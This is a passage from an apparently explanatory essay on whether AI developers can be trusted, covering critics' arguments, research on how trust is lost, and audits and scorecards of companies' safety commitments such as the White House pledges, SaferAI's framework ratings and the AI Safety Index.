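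Critics are also filtered, because the public debate gives much more room to people who have worked for the AI companies, whether they now defend them or not, than to people who stayed away. A researcher who replied to Ngo's essay described a retreat in early 2023 where their group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. The group chose not to publish the ideas, received almost no credit for this, and later had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, became one of the best-known critics of OpenAI after working there and leaving on principle. The researcher pointed out that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo who had never joined would have struggled to get noticed.

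### Why bad news counts for more

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) argued that public conflicts over hazards such as nuclear power come from distrust rather than public ignorance or irrationality. He also argued that social and technological changes systematically destroy trust.

Slovic asked 103 college students to imagine a large nuclear power plant in their community and gave them 45 invented news items about how it was run. For each item, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers and rated the strength of the effect from 1 to 7. They gave the top rating far more often to bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem, than to good news, such as a year without reported problems. The only good news that had much effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the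 legal power to shut the plant down. About 38% of students gave this item the top rating, a share that would have been unremarkable for bad news.

The experiment has limits. The students were predicting their reactions to imaginary events, and the bad events, such as a cover-up, were more dramatic than the good ones, such as a quiet year, which people expect of a power plant anyway.

Giving bad news more weight can also be reasonable. Suppose an honest company reports its test results properly 95% of the time, and a dishonest one does so 80% of the time because most results would do it no harm. A proper report is then only about 1.2 times as likely to come from the honest company, while an improper one is four times as likely to come from the dishonest company. It would take about eight proper reports to cancel out one improper one. Critics may therefore be right to give Anthropic's good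 acts little weight if those acts required little sacrifice, though its defenders sometimes complain that critics ignore them.

The asymmetry alone can't explain the two camps. If everyone weighed bad news more heavily, everyone would drift towards distrust and there would be one camp. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) helps explain why this doesn't happen. Its two surveys, about nuclear power and the food supply, tested whether people's existing trust would survive new information. Both the type of news and people's initial trust in the industry made a difference. Two people who start with different opinions of a company could therefore read the same report and still disagree. Neither survey involved AI developers, so applying the results to them is an extrapolation, though the AI industry is similar to the other two in that most people can't inspect it.

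Ngo describes a more sudden way to lose trust. He thinks people turn against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, more strongly than the concrete evidence of misbehaviour would suggest. He attributes this to how extremely earnest Altman seems. Someone who catches him lying, even about something trivial, realises that the earnestness meant nothing and revises their whole opinion at once. People who have never met Altman see only a small lie and a furious reaction, and may conclude that the critic is being unfair.

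### Charity and common knowledge

The AI safety community encourages its members to assume that people's errors are honest mistakes. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that this norm did serious damage because, together with an extreme fear of criticising powerful people, it kept the community from establishing common knowledge of who was lying and who was reasoning towards a convenient conclusion. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it, which lets people act on it together.

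Ngo's best evidence is his own behaviour. While Ngo worked at OpenAI, Altman argued that rapid progress towards powerful AI would be safer because it would reduce the "compute overhang", the stock of computing power that builds up while AI methods lag behind and that a later breakthrough could exploit all at once. Ngo remembers flinching away from the possibility that he could no longer take Altman's claims at face value. He fully accepted that Altman had misled people only when he heard of plans to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would have added to the stock Altman had said he was worried about. Ngo also found that he had once voted down a forum post on the community's attitude to AI companies, apparently because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

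Ngo's confession is good evidence about him but weaker evidence about everyone else. He says he can't find any public criticism of OpenAI that Paul Christiano, the most influential safety researcher there, made while he worked for it. But he also admits that most employees don't criticise their employers in public, so ordinary caution might be enough to explain Christiano's silence, without any special norm of charity.

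The researcher who described the 2023 retreat said that, in their experience, people seldom decide to do something terrible for money. Their beliefs shift until the profitable course seems harmless or even helpful. If that is what happened, a less charitable community would have exposed fewer liars than readers of Ngo's essay might expect, though it could still have exposed some very bad arguments.

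Ngo's aim in the essay was the same as when he criticised Samin's accusations as too vague the year before. Vague accusations and silence both fail to establish common knowledge that a company has broken a clear standard. He also still thinks the community is too trusting. A passage quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists trusting Anthropic too much among the mistakes the community is still making, and compares it with the community's earlier trust in OpenAI.

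Ngo's two positions conflict over motives. In 2025 he objected when Samin wrote about what Anthropic's head of policy must have known. In 2026 he partly sets charity aside and no longer treats people's stated motives as authoritative. For example, he notes that safety researchers had defended language models as a safer path than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Researchers at all three companies then built large language models and applied reinforcement learning to them. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the original argument was insincere. Much like Samin, he is inferring motives from a pattern of behaviour, and his inference has the same weakness, since some of those researchers might have changed their minds or never held the view.

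Ngo makes some charges that are specific enough to correct. He accused Dario Amodei of being unwilling to hold back a paper on how language models improve with scale, then retracted the charge after seeing further evidence. Nobody could have corrected a general complaint about Amodei's character in the same way.

Ngo also proposes that people with influence publicly name the beliefs on which their big decisions depend, and later say whether those beliefs proved wrong or their reasons have changed. He writes that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to push the frontier, the community and Anthropic's own staff could have responded properly when the company began pushing it. This rule would make critics' work easier by shifting some of the burden that the 2025 standard placed mostly on accusers to the people who have the information.

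### The case for qualified trust

Karnofsky and Carlsmith offer the most developed defence of working at Anthropic, and neither of them asks people to trust it completely.

Karnofsky starts from the claim that someone will build very powerful AI. Critics often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would be better off if all of them held back, but each gains by going ahead. On that view, a company that races is part of the problem. Karnofsky thinks this description is badly wrong because too many players don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may accept a chance of disaster in exchange for a chance at the most successful business in history. He expects Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew. Even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he thinks progress would slow only slightly. He would welcome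 a slowdown, but believes the world would lose more than it gained from their absence.

A leading developer can influence the industry in ways that others can't. It can invent safety measures and make them cheap enough for rivals to adopt. One of Karnofsky's examples is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that makes it much harder to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. If talented people prefer to work somewhere responsible, rivals also have to behave better to compete for them. And a company with powerful models can study them closely and publish what it finds. A developer that falls far behind loses much of this influence, so Karnofsky sees trying to win as part of the plan and not as a betrayal of it.

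Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion while conceding far more to the critics. He believes no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that its benefits don't currently justify the risk. He thinks the only viable excuse for trying is that someone else would do it anyway, and that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow Anthropic or its rivals to continue. Yet the present world seems to him worse without Anthropic, although he warns that this comparison has to include whatever its staff would be doing instead. He also thinks the company should perhaps drop out of the race alone at some point, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

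Carlsmith therefore trusts Anthropic to do valuable research and to take safety more seriously than some of its competitors, but he doesn't fully trust it to stop. This position is consistent and easier to defend than a general claim that the company is trustworthy.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that anyone who trusts a developer because of a single promise or governance mechanism will be disappointed, because circumstances change and the company may decide that the promise was a mistake. He would look at everything the company has done, give its decisions more weight than its words, and compare it with other companies that are trying to succeed. He said he could show a recruit about twenty things that Anthropic had done more responsibly than its competitors. He also said that people who can't make such a judgement should trust no AI company, and that they can still do excellent safety work.

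One advantage of this approach is that a single broken promise doesn't decide everything. But it is hard to say what would count against a verdict based on the whole record, and twenty examples chosen by an employee are no more representative than a list of charges chosen by a critic. Karnofsky acknowledges that he is not neutral, and says that knowing the founders extremely well helps him judge them. Most people who have to decide whether to trust Anthropic don't know the founders that well.

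Ngo disputes the premise that someone else would have built the technology anyway. He argues that when safety researchers at OpenAI justified their work this way, the most likely "someone else" was often another safety researcher using the same excuse. Irving's move to DeepMind is an example of safety-minded people competing with one another. Karnofsky was describing 2025, by which time many less worried people had the money and talent to continue, so he and Ngo may both be right about the periods they have in mind. If so, safety researchers helped start the race they now cite as their reason for staying in it. That is a good reason to be suspicious the next time someone at a developer says a dangerous step is inevitable, though it doesn't show that Anthropic should leave.

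### The general public

Most people have never read any of these arguments, and their distrust may have little to do with how AI companies behave. In August 2026, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) posted on his blog, Dario Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, and suspect these institutions of planning "some new way to screw them over". He thought the causes went back decades.

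Amodei has an interest in this explanation, since he is one of the leaders whose warnings others blame for the public's distrust. But polls could test it. If he is right, they should show that people distrust AI companies about as much as they distrust other technology companies, and that those who have heard the warnings are no more distrustful than those who haven't. A poll that asked only about AI couldn't settle the question, because it would leave out the comparison with other technology companies.

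He also rejected the idea of a cheerful marketing campaign. He argued that saying AI will cure cancer has become a cliché that most people find deceptive, and that actually curing cancer is what would work. He accepted that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

The critics worry most about whether a company would report a dangerous test result or stop training a dangerous model. A cure for cancer would be excellent evidence of the company's ability, but much weaker evidence that it would do either. Good performance also had little effect on the students in Slovic's study. The good news that affected them most was that people outside the plant had gained the power to close it.

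## Holding companies to their own promises

A company's own promises may be a standard that both its defenders and its critics could accept. Defenders can't easily call the standard unrealistic, because the company chose it, and critics can compare what the company said with what it did instead of guessing at anyone's motives. Someone still has to decide first what the promise required and what would count as evidence of keeping it. Companies also change their promises, and people disagree about when a change amounts to a breach.

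### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report publicly on safety. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. All made essentially the same promises, so a researcher can check sixteen companies against one text. The White House did not set up its own way to check whether companies kept them.

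Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a phrase from the text. Asking every question about every company produced 480 judgements. They used only material the companies themselves published by the end of 2024. Two of the four authors scored everything separately, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and all four then settled the disagreements.

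The average score was 53%, and individual companies ranged from 13% to 83%. The average doesn't mean that the companies kept about half their promises, because a company got a zero whenever Wang and colleagues found no public evidence good enough to earn the point. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish such evidence. A company might guard its model weights very well and say little about how, since a full description could help a thief. Earning a point also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. All sixteen companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway.

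The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. Just over half of the final answers were yes, and two people who each said yes that often at random would agree about 50% of the time, so the scorers got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. On average they disagreed on about seven of the 30 answers for each company. Each answer counts for 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between companies mean little. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

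### From a phrase to a score

In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a company's products. The White House didn't explain what empowering a team involves. It could mean hiring more people, letting the team delay a launch, or having its head report to the chief executive.

Wang and colleagues turned the phrase into the question of whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To meet their criterion, the company must explicitly mention such a team and give it sufficient resources and authority to monitor and address risks such as bias and misinformation. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they ask for resources "and/or" authority.

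Only Google and the chatbot developer Inflection passed. Google's trust and safety team carried out ethics reviews before products launched, and Inflection's safety team had the authority to block malicious users. OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee but failed because the scorers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. Meta supported teams that built safety tools, but the scorers found no evidence that it had empowered the team responsible for monitoring risks. Anthropic also failed, although it had stated a goal of speeding up safety work.

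Each of these decisions is defensible, but the scorers had to set most of the standard themselves, so a defender of OpenAI could accept all the paper's facts and still reject the company's score of zero. A company could fail because its team has the same powers under another name, or pass because it describes a weak team in confident language. Inflection's point rests on a 2023 policy, which can't show whether the team still had that authority at the end of 2024.

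Some promises also didn't apply to all the companies that made them. Four of the 30 indicators concern marking or tracing AI-generated audio and images. Companies whose main models produced only text received all four points automatically. Inflection scored 37% overall, but would have scored 27% without those four indicators.

The same practice seems to explain why the paper gives two different averages for the security of model weights, 17% and 22.9%. The average is 22.9% if Palantir gets full marks by default because it was not known to develop frontier models, and 17% if Palantir gets zero. Deciding whether the promise applied to Palantir therefore changes the average for the whole group by about six percentage points.

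The promises even left room to argue about which models they covered. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than any then available, so a company whose models never passed that level could say its obligations hadn't begun. The September text applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model regardless of these thresholds.

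Companies that grade themselves can exploit this kind of ambiguity, or simply read the text differently. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material on its models' abilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting, and required companies to share more than what was already public to meet the information-sharing commitment. Meta's reading favors the company, but the commitment doesn't clearly rule it out.

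### Rating the promises themselves

Safety frameworks are longer and more detailed than the White House text, but each company writes its own, so checking whether companies follow them would hold each company to a different standard. SaferAI, a group that works on managing risks from AI, instead assessed how much companies promise in their frameworks. Its researchers drew up 65 criteria for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, adapting them from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

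They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, if it didn't mention the matter, to 100%, if it met the highest possible standard. A score of 25% means the framework partly addresses the criterion with few details, and 50% means it takes a structured approach but leaves important gaps. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

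The median framework scored 18% and the best scored 34%. These figures aren't comparable with the 53% for the White House commitments, because SaferAI deliberately measured companies against an ideal from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. It also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a framework would get if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion.

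SaferAI takes the gap between 18% and 54% as a sign that companies could promise much more by copying one another. The argument is persuasive for governance, where the ceiling is 75% and companies can borrow risk committees and internal audits from older industries. But the ceiling for risk analysis is only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods to copy. The argument also works only if promises that are practical for one company are practical for others. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as leading developers, and SaferAI acknowledges that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

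A company scores lower for discretionary wording, such as saying it "may" take some action rather than that it "will", because outsiders then have no firm commitment to check its conduct against. On some criteria, a company can make up for such wording by letting outside auditors check its actual practice.

The study's main limitation is that it rates only what companies publish. A careful company that publishes little will score badly, and a company can score well for promises it then ignores. SaferAI also checks whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could get credit for defining a danger threshold that is far too high. Readers should also be cautious because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that finished third. But SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers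 can check whether it was too generous.

### Broken, revised, weakened or replaced

A company breaks a promise if it fails to do what the promise requires while it is in force. It formally revises a promise if it openly changes the text through its usual procedure and gives reasons. If the new text demands less and the company doesn't explain the change, it has quietly weakened the promise. A company can also replace a promise with one of a different kind, openly or quietly, so a single change may fit more than one description.

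Openly revising a promise harms the people who relied on it, but they at least know that they need to reconsider. If a company quietly weakens the promise instead, they may go on relying on wording it has removed.

Some breaches are trivial. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its framework and reported finishing its latest round of tests three days past a three-month deadline. It also admitted that some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In response, it openly extended the interval between tests to six months, saying that rushed tests were of lower quality. The change made the rule easier to keep, but the stated reason is at least plausible.

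Quiet weakening is easiest to see by laying two versions of a document side by side, as SaferAI did for xAI and Google DeepMind:

| Company and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, telling law enforcement | would notify "immediately" | "may notify" |
| Google DeepMind, updating its safety arguments | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating", for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

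SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes. It acknowledges that a company may improve its internal practice while simplifying its public documents, or may learn that its original commitment was badly designed. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell either case from a retreat. A new version can also be weaker in some places and stronger in others. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a panel of outside experts, credited Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation and misalignment.

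Other changes are public but easy to miss. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. This was a formal revision, which Anthropic recorded in its public log and described as minor. But a reader who remembered the earlier text would have overestimated the protection when Anthropic first applied the standard to a model later that month.

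### Anthropic's promise to pause

The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was part of a system that required stricter safeguards as models' abilities became more dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the promise covered deployment as well as development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

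The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its main reason is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It also considered keeping the old structure and defining the future safeguards so they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

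Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but those promises depend on its rivals. They cover models it calls "highly capable", which could, for example, achieve two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace in a single year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it says it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it will also delay if strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their safety measures.

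Neither condition covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic expects it may face such a race, and that is where the old promise would have hurt the company most. Even when a condition might apply, Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

Anthropic now offers more disclosure in place of the old promise. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These promises are easier to check than the old one, since anyone can see whether a report has appeared, but they are less protective because Anthropic could publish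 an alarming report and continue. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as any company is.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments from AI companies worthless. On the definitions above, the change was an open revision that replaced one kind of promise with another. Anthropic says it had the required safeguards in place for the levels its models had reached or might have reached, so it had not yet had to pause.

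The critics can accept that and still have a serious complaint. A promise to pause is valuable mainly when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew this one when it thought such a time might be coming. Someone who had taken a job there because of the promise lost what they were relying on, whatever the change is called. But the old promise had already become less firm than many people remember. SaferAI points out that in the 2025 version, Anthropic wrote that if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

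The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic reverse its change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. This is a reason to read their judgement with some care, though readers can check it against the old and new texts, which are public.

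The shift towards comparing risks with those of competitors has another drawback. If every company judges its risk against what others have already released, one company that lowers its standards makes it easier for the rest to follow. SaferAI raises this concern about the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta as well as Anthropic's. It also reports the reply of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage. Both problems are real, and a single company's framework can't solve both.

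### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, called Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. It promised that, over the following four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured would go towards working out how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI could otherwise have used that computing power to build or sell its products.

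In 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it had committed the computing power to "AI safety over a multi-year period" and was still upholding the commitment. It said it had meant the pledge from the start to cover safety work throughout the company, and not only the work of one team.

Critics answered that people in and around OpenAI had understood the pledge to be for the Superalignment team, and that the team never received the promised share. OpenAI has a reasonable defence on the first point, because its original announcement also said it expected many teams to contribute. The change of purpose is harder to defend, because "AI safety" can include stopping today's chatbots from helping with fraud, which has little to do with controlling a superintelligence. OpenAI therefore seems to have replaced a narrow promise with a broader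 one that is easier to keep, while maintaining that nothing had changed.

People also misunderstood the size of the pledge. The senators asked about 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, but OpenAI had promised 20% of what it had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power grew tenfold, 20% of the original amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI used the narrower wording in its reply without pointing out the difference.

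Nobody can yet say that OpenAI has broken the literal promise, because the four years run until July 2027. Even then, an outsider would need figures that OpenAI holds on how much computing power it had secured in 2023 and what it later used that power for.

### xAI's release of Grok 4

xAI's case looks most like an ordinary breach. Its framework committed it to share the results of its safety tests. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that serves much the same purpose as a system card. SaferAI uses the release as its example of a company failing to follow through on a stated commitment, and gives no explanation from xAI.

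In February, xAI published a draft framework with specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. In August, xAI published the final version with the thresholds removed.

xAI could argue that a draft doesn't bind anyone. That is a fair defence of changing the thresholds, since the purpose of a draft is to find out what needs changing. It is a weaker excuse for withholding the test results, because outsiders could have used them to judge whether the thresholds were sensible. There may also be an innocent explanation for removing the thresholds, such as a discovery that the tests were poor measures of real danger, but readers can't assess a reason that xAI hasn't given them.

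OpenAI had a milder lapse of the same kind in 2024. In its framework, it said it would publish a model's risk level in each category it tracked. When it released GPT-4o that May, it said only that the model was no higher than "medium" in any of them. OpenAI later published the breakdown in a system card, which repaired much of the breach but came too late for anyone who wanted to judge the model at release.

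### The advantage of promising little

Judging companies by whether they keep their promises gives them a reason to make fewer. SaferAI lists six companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks, following an international summit in Seoul in 2024, but had not done so. One is the French developer Mistral. The Chinese developer DeepSeek never made the promise. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both companies to publish a full framework. Only Mistral has broken this promise, although neither company has given the public what a framework is supposed to provide.

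Within a framework, vague promises are also harder to break than precise ones. Anthropic can be faulted for missing a testing deadline by three days because it had set a precise deadline and reported missing it. A company that promised to test its models "regularly" would have had nothing to report. Likewise, if xAI had removed its thresholds in June instead of August, Grok 4 would not have exceeded any threshold in its framework, but it would have been just as dangerous. Legal penalties for breaking a published framework, which California has introduced, could give companies more reason to write vaguely.

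Rating the strength of the promises, as SaferAI does, pushes companies to make stronger ones. But SaferAI acknowledges that public ratings may encourage companies to do so mainly for the sake of their reputation. A company that never intended to keep a promise to pause could get credit for it for years, because the conditions for pausing might never arise.

Having every company make the same promises, as the White House did, removes the advantage of promising less than rivals. But a company can still refuse to sign, and a text that sixteen businesses will sign is likely to contain vague phrases such as "commit generally to empowering".

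SaferAI recommends that companies publish a log of changes to their frameworks, with reasons. Anthropic already keeps one. Critics can use such a log to count the promises a company weakened as well as those it broke, so a company can hide little by rewriting a promise shortly before it becomes inconvenient. DeepSeek has made no promises, so it would have no changes to log.

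## Scorecards that grade whole companies

A scorecard is a published rating that combines many scored questions, called indicators, into one grade for a whole company. Its makers choose the questions, so they can ask every company about the same things whatever it has promised, and a company that makes no promises can still get a bad grade. They also choose how to combine the answers, and these choices can matter as much as the evidence.

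### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since November 2024. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment covers how companies test their models for dangerous abilities.
- Current Harms covers results on standard safety tests and harm that products have reportedly caused.
- Safety Frameworks covers the published policies on severe risks.
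- Existential Safety covers plans for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing covers what companies disclose and how they lobby.

The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters companies rarely publish, such as financial ties to outside testers. They then sorted the evidence into grading sheets for seven outside experts. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well, using a written scale from A to F, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It publishes the evidence but keeps the individual grades confidential.

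| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
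| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

No company scored above D+ in Existential Safety, the weakest domain. Reviewers also found that no company had tested the graded models with human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Almost no company had its safety tests independently reviewed, and OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had already been using the model widely for some time when outside testing finished.

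The letter grades look more precise than they are. The institute seems to round scores down, which would explain why xAI got an F with a score of 0.65 when a D- starts at 0.7. If it had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have received a B- and only Mistral would have failed. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and the full report gives its grade as C in the table and C+ in the text.

### How whistleblowing evidence became a grade

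The four Governance and Accountability indicators cover the company's legal structure, whether it publishes a whistleblowing policy, how good that policy is, and how the company has treated employees who raised concerns.

On legal structure, the grading sheet describes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in detail and explains that a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business. It records little more about the structure of Google DeepMind and Meta than that each is a for-profit company.

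To judge the policies, the institute's staff drew up 29 items based on international standards and the needs of AI safety. One item is whether the company acknowledges a report within seven days, and another is whether it watches for retaliation for a year after an investigation. Staff scored each item from 0 to 10, and gave a zero if they found no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company scored above 1.0.

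The reviewers gave these four companies much more varied grades for the whole domain. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. The quality of their policies can't explain most of that spread, so the reviewers must have relied heavily on the other indicators.

Their comments point to how the companies had treated people. Meta had won an arbitration ruling barring a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. OpenAI had fired an executive who opposed a planned erotica feature, though it said the reason was sexual discrimination by the executive. An AI engineer claimed that Google had fired him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google denied. The sheet for Google also includes a sales employee's whistleblowing claim, which a judge had dismissed, so the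 number of entries is a poor measure of misconduct.

The sheet lists no known retaliation by Anthropic. It highlights Anthropic's decision in July 2024 to give up non-disparagement clauses, an episode that Samin counts against the company.

On the institute's scale, a B means "minor gaps in enforcement or transparency". Anthropic scored 3 out of 10 for how it investigates reports and zero for checking whether its whistleblowing system works, which some readers would call more than minor gaps. A reviewer might reasonably have given more weight to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Because the individual grades are confidential, readers can't tell whether any reviewer did, or whether the B was unanimous or the average of an A and a C.

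Reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no public whistleblowing policy and no reported cases of retaliation. Some reviewers saw little to evaluate, while others noted the absence of incidents. All three received an F. Alibaba received a D-, although it had fired an employee who publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. Alibaba's slightly higher grade may reflect its code of ethics, which mentions whistleblower procedures and forbids retaliation.

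### What changed between editions

In its first scorecard, in 2024, the Future of Life Institute graded companies on 42 indicators and gave Meta an F, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Anthropic got the highest grade of the six companies, a C, and the rest received a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By December 2025 the institute was grading eight companies, and *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that few grades rose above a C.

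The 2026 edition added Mistral to the companies it grades. It also added a reviewer and two indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military use. Reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, citing a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran that killed many civilians. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know whether the military had used the company's model in the strike. Anthropic still received the highest grade for Current Harms, a B-.

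A company's grade can therefore change because the company, the questions or the panel changed. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, so comparisons between the last two editions are fairly sound. Comparisons with 2024 are much weaker. Anthropic's rise from C to C+ since then means little, but Meta's rise from F to D+ is harder to dismiss.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

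The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much companies disclose about foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models that companies can adapt for many products. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use and effects. Because all indicators count equally, a topic's weight in the total depends on how many indicators cover it. For example, nine points depend on disclosures about computing power and only five on the group of indicators about risks.

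Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to file reports, and seven agreed. The team used public documents to compile reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude also searched for information about these six. For each company, there were on average 13 indicators out of 100 where the agent found relevant material that the human searchers had missed, and eight where it missed material they had found. Even specialists can overlook what a company has published, which is a reason for caution when a scorecard counts missing evidence as a failure.

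Two people separately scored every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of their 1,300 judgements. The team then sent each company its draft scores. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored much higher than those that didn't, and Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend considerably on the effort companies put in.

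A ten-point gap between two companies might therefore reflect how much time their staff spent answering questions. This is less of a flaw here than it would be in a safety rating, because the team publishes the reports, so the public learns something from that work.

The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe this as a deterioration in transparency, but they also kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55, and adapted the other 36 from earlier ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

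The set of companies graded also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that four newcomers scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 mean would have been about 49, so the fall in the mean is weak evidence that companies became more secretive. Better evidence is a company withholding information it used to publish. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

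### AI Lab Watch

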